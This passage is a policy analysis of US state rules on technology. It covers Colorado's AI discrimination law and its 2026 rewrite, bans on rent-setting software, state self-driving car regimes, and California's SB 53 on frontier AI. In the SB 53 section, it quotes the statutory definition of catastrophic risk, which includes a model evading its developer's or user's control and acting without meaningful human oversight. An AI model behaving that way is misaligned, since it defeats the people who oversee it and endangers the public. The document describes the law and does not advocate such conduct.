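The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also borrowed from outside the states. It measured a company's risk management against a framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its terms "high-risk" and "deployers" also appear in the European Union's AI Act.

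A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a decision with a significant effect on somebody's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The developers who built such a system and the deployers who used it had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A company that completed the listed paperwork would be presumed to have done so, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

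By covering developers, Colorado filled a gap that New York City could not easily close. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere, and that employers rarely have access to the data they would need to test a vendor's model. Colorado could put duties on anyone doing business in the state.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations on 17 May 2024 and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before its duties began in February 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Legislators in other states therefore had an untested model that Colorado's own governor wanted changed.

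### The bills that followed Colorado's

The copies fared badly. Three of the most prominent went as follows:

- **Virginia:** the legislature passed a similar bill on high-risk AI in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March.
- **Texas:** Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first draft resembled Colorado's law. The version that the governor signed in June 2025 instead prohibits a short list of practices, including building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.
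- **Connecticut:** the state Senate passed Maroney's bill in both 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on it. In 2026 the state enacted rules on AI in employment, which reach tools that are a "substantial factor" in a decision.

Texas kept the subject of Colorado's law but dropped much of its content. Under Colorado's law, the sales employer whose software passed 30% of women and 50% of men would have had to look for that gap. The Texas prohibition requires intent, so the gap alone would not be a violation, because a badly trained program can produce it unintentionally. But companies can understand the Texas rule quickly, and the state got it into force.

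Connecticut's experience reverses the usual pattern of a leader and its followers. Colorado passed a design that began in Connecticut but failed there. A phrase from that design then became law in Connecticut in the same month that Colorado deleted it.

### What Colorado changed in 2026

In August 2025, before Colorado's law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that postponed its start to 30 June 2026, according to GLACIS (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that, after a federal lawsuit against the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer. The Trump administration was also challenging state AI laws at the time.

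By March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group had drafted a replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Its label, "Version: KILO", may mean it was the eleventh version, since K is the eleventh letter. Rodriguez then sponsored Senate Bill 189, which has almost the same title. The legislature received the bill on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed the original law in 2024 by 41 votes to 22.

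Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It repeals the 2024 law and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in most of the same fields. These are the main differences:

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
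| Risk programme | Deployers must run one and review it regularly | None |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible, explaining the system's purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
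| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, the system's role, with details of the system and data on request |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable, under a stricter definition of review |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Mostly free of the risk programme and assessments | No exemption for size |
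| Time to correct a violation | No guaranteed period, but a defence for some companies that find and fix problems | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

Only the attorney general can enforce either version, and neither gives individuals a new right to sue. The 2026 law still requires developers to tell deployers about a system's uses, training data and limits, but they no longer have to explain how they tested the system for discrimination. Legal services are no longer covered. Hospitals and other bodies under the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the 2026 law, except when they act as employers.

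The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) included a 60-day correction period when it was introduced. Legislators removed it before passing the law, and it came back two years later.

### A correction or a dilution?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law now concentrates on what AI systems do to people instead of on the technology. There is good support for seeing the change as a refinement. Polis had asked for changes from the start, a working group spent a long time on the draft, and the sponsor of the original law sponsored its replacement.

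Some protections also became stronger. The 2024 law promised an appeal with human review but did not define that review, so an employee who approved whatever the software produced might have met the requirement. The 2026 law requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, considers the available evidence, and does not default to the system's output. It also voids contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

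Colorado's law still has a wide scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares it with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. Colorado's law covers software that guides or assists a decision, at organisations of any size, while California's rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, and only to larger companies or those that handle a lot of personal data. However, California requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, subject to exceptions.

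DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) gives the opposite reading, pointing to the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid Colorado because of the 2024 law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the revision to growing concern about overregulation in Colorado, Washington and Europe.

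This could count as learning, because the usual definition includes learning from political experience. Legislators knew how much political trouble the 2024 law had caused and what companies predicted it would cost, and those predictions may have been right. But no company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the law, so nobody in Colorado has found out whether the assessments reduce discrimination.

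Colorado's 2026 law only partly follows the evidence available from New York City. Wright's students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average without finding what they were looking for, which is a strong argument for sending notices directly to the people affected. Colorado now lets companies rely on a public notice before a decision, but they must still give an explanation to anyone who gets a bad outcome.

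The larger loss is that disparities between groups are harder to detect. If a Denver employer uses the program from the sales example, a rejected woman can learn that software ranked her, correct an error in her data and ask a person to look again. But she can't learn from this that women get through at 0.6 times the men's rate, because calculating that ratio requires data on all 700 applicants. The 2024 law required the employer to look for such patterns every year. Under the 2026 law, an employer may still look, since discrimination law applies as before, but it no longer has to.

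I would say this diluted the duties that prevent harm but improved the remedies available afterwards. A well-funded enforcer could make up for some of the difference, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

The detailed rules for Colorado's law are still in dispute. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the attorney general to wait at least 12 months after publishing final rules before applying them. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same consultation. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the start,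 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the department has brought and how many companies used the correction period. These reports will give other states the first hard evidence about Colorado's approach.

### The bans on rent-setting software

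In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that many large landlords were using software from a Texas company, RealPage, that recommended rents based partly on private data from competing landlords. Critics called this price-fixing by computer.

The concern can be illustrated with two landlords who each let 100 flats at $2,000 a month and earn $200,000. If only one raises the rent to $2,200, tenants go to the other, and the first lets only 85 flats and earns $187,000. If both raise it, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so each lets 95 flats and earns $209,000. Each landlord would like to raise the rent but fears that the other won't follow. A program that uses both landlords' books to advise them both can remove that fear without the two ever speaking.

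In 2024, San Francisco's supervisors passed the first local ban on landlords using, or companies selling, an "algorithmic device" that processes "non-public competitor data" to advise on rents or on whether to leave a flat empty. Philadelphia followed that October, Minneapolis and Berkeley in March 2025, and Jersey City and Seattle within the next few months. San Francisco's focus on confidential data from competing landlords gave later drafters a definition of the practice that they could reuse.

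Events outside the cities contributed to this spread. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, and tenants brought class actions, so councils in different cities were reacting to the same accusations. They could learn about the software without each other's example, but they still needed legal text to ban it, and San Francisco's ordinance provided that.

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025, arguing that advice on prices is speech protected by the First Amendment, and the city held off enforcing its ban. The company's cases elsewhere ended in compromise. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to generate its recommendations, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. By then, landlords had agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million to settle class actions.

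In October 2025, New York's governor signed a statewide ban on software that coordinates rents, and California's signed a law against using shared pricing algorithms to restrain competition in any industry. New York strengthened the rule by covering software that pools rival landlords' data even if the data is public, which closes a loophole in San Francisco's wording. RealPage sued over New York's law too, in November 2025. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban on such software in 2025, but Governor Polis vetoed it.

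### Why a narrow ban may travel better

The rent bans spread from one city to two large states in a little over a year, with their main prohibition intact. No other state adopted Colorado's duty of care in that time, and Colorado then dropped it. Several differences between the two kinds of rule could explain these outcomes.

A ban on one practice is short enough for a council with one lawyer to adopt, and it has few opponents. The bans on rent-setting software threatened a handful of vendors and their larger customers, whereas Colorado's law gave banks, hospitals, insurers, schools and employers each a reason to ask for an exemption. Both versions of the Colorado law contain pages of exemptions.

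Compliance with a prohibition is also easier to judge. An investigator can ask a software company whether its product uses competitors' private rents, and the answer is yes or no. Whether an employer took "reasonable care" depends on expert opinion, and in New York City, whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision depends on the employer's account of its own practices. A prohibition needs no routine paperwork, so it works without an agency to read assessments.

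Bans on rent-setting software also largely meet the conditions that protect a rule from competition between jurisdictions. A landlord cannot move a building to a city with looser rules, and the harm falls on local tenants, who notice rent increases. Tenant groups were already organised. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, usually does not know that software was involved.

New York City's hiring law is a useful test because it covers a narrow subject but requires audits instead of banning a practice. Many bills used its template, so a narrow subject seems to help a text spread. Yet most employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, which suggests that a narrow subject does little to make a rule effective unless the rule is equally clear about what it requires or forbids. The Texas law also supports this, since it passed after its sponsor replaced general duties with specific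 prohibitions.

Three lines of policy are too few to separate these explanations, and the Justice Department's lawsuit against RealPage helped the rent bans. Polis's veto shows that a narrow ban can fail because one person with the power to stop it disagrees. Colorado's 2026 law covers most of the same fields as the original, yet it passed almost unanimously once it dropped the preventive duties. Opposition may depend less on how many subjects a law covers than on how much work it gives companies before anything has gone wrong.

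Narrow bans protect people only from the practice they name. San Francisco's rent ordinance bars landlords from taking rent advice from a program that pools competitors' private data. Landlords there can still use a program to choose tenants, and the ordinance doesn't apply even if that program accepts 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another.

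## Did states lower safety requirements to attract self-driving vehicles?

Unlike landlords, companies that test self-driving cars can move to a state with looser rules. Uber left San Francisco for Arizona in December 2016 after a dispute over a California permit. Fifteen months later, one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix. The episode is consistent with a race to the bottom, but it does not show what other states did or whether lighter rules made the roads more dangerous.

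### Who regulates the car, and who regulates the driver

The federal government traditionally regulates how companies design and equip vehicles. States license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write traffic law. Cities manage streets and kerbs, though many states bar them from making their own rules for self-driving vehicles.

This division assumes that the vehicle and the driver are separate. In a self-driving car, the driver is software inside the vehicle. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* that this can leave gaps in oversight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, acknowledged in December 2024 that the data and methods for comprehensive safety standards did not yet exist. It proposed a voluntary national programme, which has not advanced since the change of administration.

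States therefore had no agreed safety standard to lower. They could decide whether a company needed permission, what it had to disclose, how much insurance it had to carry, whether a human had to sit in the car, and who could order the car off the road.

Many states did adopt the same vocabulary, using the scale of automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 3, the car drives itself but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no human within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. Most commercial services today are Level 4. The scale defines terms but sets no safety test, so a state can adopt all of it without adding any safety requirement.

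States have also copied the SAE automation levels unevenly. Some classify Level 3 vehicles as fully automated, while others include only Levels 4 and 5, so "fully automated" can describe a car that needs a human or one that does not. Georgia's law uses some SAE terms without defining the levels, although it allows cars to run with no human operator inside.

### From Nevada to Tempe

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving vehicles in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. California required companies to get a permit and carry liability insurance before testing on public roads. Florida required insurance but no permit, and in 2016 it dropped its rule that a driver be present. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, praises the state for limiting extra permits and approvals, and describes the states' differing policies as competitive.

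Governor Doug Ducey issued Arizona's first executive order on self-driving vehicles in August 2015, and the legislature considered two related bills in 2017 but enacted neither, according to the National Academies. Tay's *Who's in the Driver's Seat?*, a case study of Tempe that relies largely on press reports for this history, describes Ducey's rules as looser than California's. For example, Arizona did not require companies to report disengagements, which occur when a test car switches from driving itself to human control.

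Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because its cars could not yet drive themselves continuously. California revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, made clear on Twitter that Uber would be welcome in his state, and the company moved the whole fleet there. Tay also cites press allegations that Ducey had let Uber start testing in August 2016 without telling the public. Emails between the two sides showed a close relationship but nothing illegal.

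On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

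This is the strongest evidence that light regulation contributed to a death. But a California permit might not have prevented the crash, because California also relied on companies to train their own test drivers.

States mostly did not tighten their rules after the Tempe crash, although visible harm to local people should lead them to do so. Ducey suspended Uber's tests but kept the rules Uber had operated under, including an order from earlier that month that let companies run cars with nobody inside if they certified that the cars met certain conditions. California began accepting applications for driverless tests two weeks after the crash, under rules it had already approved. Officials in both states could treat the death as one company's failure. The public knew little about the crash, and none of the 11 people Tay interviewed in 2020 knew the details of how it happened.

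### California's permits and the lighter regimes

A company needs permission from two agencies to run robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers, according to Policy@Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024).

In 2025 the DMV released a draft revision of its rules, which Buckley and colleagues summarise. Before a company tests cars with nobody inside, the draft would require it to:

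- show that it can pay $5 million in damages
- test the cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads they will use
- tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles
- monitor each car, and any communication link to a remote operator, continuously
- give the highway patrol a plan for dealing with a car that has stopped or crashed.

The company would then report each collision within ten days and report its monthly mileage and disengagements once a year. The DMV could suspend a permit if it found an unreasonable risk to the public.

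The fees are trivial for such companies. A firm testing 25 cars with 40 drivers would pay $3,600 for the first ten cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each of two further sets, for a total of $3,700 over two years. The main burden is disclosure and delay. Even in California, the company itself judges whether its cars are safe enough for a given area, while the DMV reviews the paperwork and certifications.

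Companies objected, with some reason, that disengagement reports can mislead. If one firm logs 100 disengagements over 10,000 miles in a crowded city centre and another logs ten over 10,000 miles of empty suburban road, the second firm looks ten times better, but its software may be worse. That is a reason to read the figures carefully rather than to go without them, as Arizona did.

The duty to disclose mattered in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person along the road. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, later told the US Senate that some companies had been "at best, sloppy with their safety-critical data", giving Cruise as one of two examples (Smith, in *Professor Bryant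 Walker Smith’s Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*). California's strict rules did not prevent the accident, just as Arizona's light rules had not prevented Uber's, but they let the DMV suspend Cruise's permits and gave it grounds to do so.

Texas long had some of the lightest rules for self-driving vehicles. Its 2017 law let cars run with no human on board and required no permit. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a driver. Companies still certify their own vehicles, including that the vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. But they must also give emergency services a plan, and the state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

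California began allowing heavy self-driving lorries in 2026, when it adopted regulations covering them. Its earlier rules excluded vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, so the driverless freight business grew up in other states. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and Gatik delivers for Walmart and PepsiCo in Arizona, Arkansas and Texas. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak had California permits by August 2026. Kodiak's permit allows it to test with a safety driver on board.

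The strictest large state has loosened one of its limits, while one of the most permissive has added a requirement that companies must meet before operating. A race to the bottom would explain the first change but not the second.

### What the permissive states required

Buckley and colleagues reproduce a comparison of state laws as of June 2023, covering 35 states and Washington, D.C. Of these, 23 allowed deployment, meaning ordinary use on public roads, though three of them allowed it only for commercial vehicles. Another 11 allowed only testing. Sorting them by what they required gives this picture:

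| Requirement | 11 places that allowed only testing | 23 states that allowed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Human on board in every case | 6 | 0 |
| Human on board depending on the level of automation | 1 | 9 |
| No human on board required | 3 | 13 |
| Question not addressed | 1 | 1 |
| Specific sum of insurance | 6, all $5 million | 6, from $1 million to $5 million |

A state that lets companies run driverless cars can hardly require a driver in every one, so the first row is nearly true by definition. The insurance row is more informative. Only about a quarter of the deployment states required a specific amount of insurance, compared with just over half of the testing-only places. Oklahoma and Pennsylvania required $1 million. But Tennessee, which required neither a human on board nor a licensed operator, required $5 million, as much as California. A state can use light rules to attract companies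 and still make them pay for the damage they cause.

Pennsylvania comes closest to lowering a safety requirement to attract the industry. Its law once required a human in the driver's seat. Good Morning America reported that the sponsors of a bill to remove that requirement said they wanted to boost the state's self-driving industry, which included eight private companies and a test lab at Carnegie Mellon University. By June 2023 the comparison listed Pennsylvania as a deployment state without the requirement.

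Factors other than light rules also influenced where companies went. Nearly all testing and deployment takes place in the southern half of the country, including Texas, Arizona, Florida and California, and clear weather may explain as much of this as law does. Robotaxis run in Phoenix and Austin, but also in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where the rules are strictest.

The difference between testing vehicles and selling rides probably explains this. A company can test in any state with suitable roads, which is why Uber could leave San Francisco within days. To sell rides, though, it needs a dense city with many paying customers, and San Francisco has enough of them to justify getting two sets of permits. Competition between states should therefore be strongest during testing and weaken as services reach the public. Lorries fall in between, because a freight company can choose its first route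 but eventually needs the ports and warehouses of the largest states.

### Learning or competing?

The main study of how these laws spread, Robles and Mallinson's *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private companies. It combined an analysis of pairs of states with 13 interviews of officials from 12 states. Income per head, ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced adoption, according to Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*. Robles told the university that "States don't compete" but work together.

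Other records show that officials studied other states' laws. Montana's legislative staff surveyed these laws in a briefing by Nowakowski and Henneman (2019). An earlier version of the briefing noted that NHTSA encourages states to review each other's legislation and work towards consistency. In New Jersey, staff reviewed every state's statutes and pending bills for the Law Revision Commission's *Autonomous Motor Vehicles* (2020). Neither Montana nor New Jersey was listed among the states allowing testing or deployment in June 2023. Learning from other states can also lead a legislature to wait, which a study of adopters alone will miss.

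More recently, Minnesota lawmakers considered a pilot for convoys of electronically linked lorries hauling sugar beet. The pilot was modelled on a programme in neighbouring North Dakota, which also grows sugar beet and has similar winters.

"Learning, not competition" is still too simple. Some of the interviewees were chief information officers, who run a state's computing and are less likely than a governor to see policy as a contest for investment. The help from companies is also ambiguous. If a developer tells a transport official that a neighbouring state's permits delayed its launch by a year, the official learns something true about permits and also learns how to attract the developer. Robles and Mallinson would be right to record this as learning, though it could also fairly be described as competition.

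Politicians have been open about the second motive. In 2026, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a bill that would have required a human in self-driving lorries, warning in his veto message that the bill "risks preventing Coloradans from being on the cutting edge of innovation".

State traits also explain part of the pattern. *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024) tried to predict which of 48 states would make a human backup driver optional. The strongest predictors included Democratic electoral votes per head, population density, road deaths per head and the tonnage passing through ports. But the study started with 55 traits for 48 states, so some could match the outcome by chance even after careful trimming. Like the Brookings analysis of AI bills, it also left out what neighbouring states had done.

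If states had been competing to lower safety requirements, their laws should have become more alike. Mallinson and colleagues compared state laws from 2010 to 2023 on six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing, operators, testing and data privacy. They found wide differences on almost every subject. Eighteen states had authorised testing, under varying conditions, and only five had addressed the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. A firm operating in several states has to learn each set of rules, and investors worry that young companies will struggle to expand.

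The count needs some care because it includes laws with little connection to self-driving. One Connecticut provision lets the transport commissioner enter private land to fix hazards to rail and transit services, and an Indiana law changes fuel taxes. The finding on privacy is more useful. Privacy protection, which brings a state no investment and which few voters have asked for, hardly spread.

### The uniform act that states did not take up

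States could have reduced these differences by adopting the *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, which the Uniform Law Commission approved in July 2019. The commission is a body of lawyers, judges and legislative staff that drafts laws for all the states.

The act's main mechanism is the "automated driving provider", a company that declares itself to the state and accepts legal responsibility as the driver. If a family's car runs a red light while driving itself, the provider gets the ticket, even if a parent was in the front seat. A state would register a self-driving car only if a recognised provider had accepted responsibility for it, and could suspend the registration if the provider failed to meet its duties. States that adopted the act could recognise one another's providers. The act does not cover remote driving or testing for research.

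No state appears to have enacted the whole act, though state laws include some of its terms. A legal review that Buckley and colleagues cite still urged states to adopt it in 2024.

The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act required a provider to have helped develop the driving system, filed a safety report with NHTSA or registered there as a manufacturer. *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, advised states to wait and warned that this requirement could shut out a car rental firm that simply bought a fleet. It also wanted the act to stop cities making their own rules, as ALEC's rival model bill, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*, would do. Safety officials, by contrast, thought a Washington State bill with a similar registration system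 was too weak. Their comments, published by the Washington State Transportation Commission, objected that the bill gave the licensing department no way to check a vehicle's safety beyond the company's assurances.

The second obstacle was timing, because by 2019 many states, including those with the most testing, had already passed laws that they would have had to rewrite.

The third is that the act's main benefit depends on how many states have adopted it. The first state to adopt it would have had to do all the work of amending its vehicle code, with no other state's providers to recognise. The insurance commissioners' bulletin on AI was easier to adopt because it needed no new statute.

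In *The Policy Landscape of Autonomous Vehicles & the ULC's AV Act*, Hockstad (2023) counted four different insurance requirements on a drive from Texas to Florida, along with two approaches to licensing and two to liability for maintenance.

### The contest in 2026

The number of states open to driverless vehicles grew quickly, then almost stopped growing. Hockstad cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety count of 20 deployment states in 2023. Kentucky became the 25th in April 2024, according to RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), which welcomes the trend. Two years later, a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* showed 26. The three counts may use different definitions of deployment, but the slowdown is too large for that alone to explain it.

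Organised labour is a large part of the reason. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. By early May, bills to expand the technology had stalled in at least eight states, including New York (Bloomberg Government, *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide*, 2026). Unions raised road safety and local control as well as jobs, which gave them allies that a campaign about jobs alone might not have.

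The union has had much less success with its own bills, which would require a human on board self-driving lorries. Polis and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, both Democrats, have each vetoed such a bill twice. Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025, and in 2026 one passed the Alaska House unanimously but stalled in the Senate. In August 2026 the Teamsters sued the California DMV over its new rules for self-driving vehicles, alleging that the agency had not properly assessed the economic effects or allowed enough public comment.

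Uber's car had a human on board when it crashed, which weakens the safety case for requiring one. Buckley and colleagues cite research warning that people who supervise automated systems grow complacent and react late when they need to take over. A trained and rested driver on a motorway might still prevent crashes, especially in a system's early years. But a law that requires only a person in the seat, with no rules on training, fatigue or attention, would repeat the arrangement that failed in Tempe.

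Both sides can now block bills more easily than they can pass them, and the effect of a blocked bill depends on the state's existing law. In June 2023 New York's law required a human operator in the vehicle, so a stalled bill there leaves driverless services illegal. Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon were missing from the June 2023 comparison, which suggests that they had no comparable statute. If that is still so, defeating a driverless bill there leaves the vehicles without specific rules, under traffic codes that assume a human driver. A company could argue that nothing forbids its cars, and a police officer or insurer could disagree, with no permit, crash report or emergency plan to rely on. In those states the unions have blocked a law favorable to the industry but have not won the rule they wanted.

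Washington, D.C., allows companies only to test self-driving vehicles, and several operators are testing there while they wait for permission to open a service.

### What the crash data can and cannot settle

The best-known safety results come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2025 its researchers published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

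The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its staff chose the comparison, but the study was peer reviewed, crash reports are public, and the differences are far larger than any plausible error in estimating how often humans crash.

The study comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is poor evidence about state law because it does not compare one set of rules with another. Waymo ran the same technology under light rules in Phoenix and Austin and under strict ones in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona's light rules left safety to the companies, and Waymo had a good record there while Uber had a fatal crash.

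Comparing strict and lax states directly would take far more driverless miles than most of them have. Suppose driverless cars in a strict state cause one death every 80 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers, and that lax rules double the rate. After 50 million miles, the lax state would expect 1.25 deaths but still have about a 29% chance of none. The strict state would have about a 54% chance of none, so both states could record no deaths even though one was twice as dangerous.

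The industry's total mileage on American public roads is growing quickly. Buckley and colleagues cite a 2025 count of over 145 million miles, and Pluribus News has since reported 360 million. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare sooner, but states would have to record them, and the miles driven, in the same way. A federal order requires companies to report crashes in every state, but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. California collects monthly mileage from companies that test there, so anyone can calculate their test cars' crash rates. In Arizona, that calculation depends largely on what the company chooses to publish.

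## How did one state's frontier AI law become a template?

State laws on frontier models rely on disclosure even more than California's robotaxi rules do. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, but no developer needs a safety permit to train or release a model. California enacted the first such law in September 2025. New York replaced its own version with wording close to California's in March 2026, and Illinois enacted a similar law that July.

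### What the laws try to prevent

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, contains the definition that later states reused. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of these things:

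- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes most of the harms that other AI laws address. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants does not pose a catastrophic risk under it, and neither does a model whose failure wipes out a company's share value.

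A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. That many calculations would take about 58 days on 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second. Most of the duties, and all the civil penalties, apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These laws reach companies in other states because they apply to any developer that offers a covered model locally. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company in Texas can avoid the law only by giving up its New York users. The duty to publish has an even wider effect, because people in any state can read a safety plan on a company's website. This part of the law therefore produces a California effect without extra work for the company.

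### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it that August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It would also have imposed duties on auditors.

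Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". But the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models, and it adds the revenue test. Its opening findings leave smaller developers to future legislation. Industry opposition to SB 1047's heavier duties probably explains the difference between the two bills better than the veto message does.

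Newsom also commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and testing by outsiders. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had the backing of three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a bill analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). These are its main duties:

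- **Safety framework:** A large developer publishes how it will identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. It must review the framework every year and follow it.
- **Transparency report:** With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and says how far outside testers were involved.
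- **Internal use:** The company sends the state a confidential summary of risks from models it uses in-house, normally every three months.
- **Incident reports:** The state must hear about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- **Whistleblowers:** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.
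- **Penalties:** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law gets much of its force from requiring companies to follow their frameworks, but each company writes its own. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model that could help a biology student make a dangerous virus until outside testers have approved its safeguards. Developer B promises only that senior staff will consider the risk. If both release such a model without outside testing, A has broken the law but B may not have. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little. The main pressure to promise more is that investors, journalists and legislators can read and compare the promises.

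The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest firms.

CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. They also dropped a proposal for the attorney general to recommend extending the bill to risky developers below its thresholds. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

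### New York changes its text

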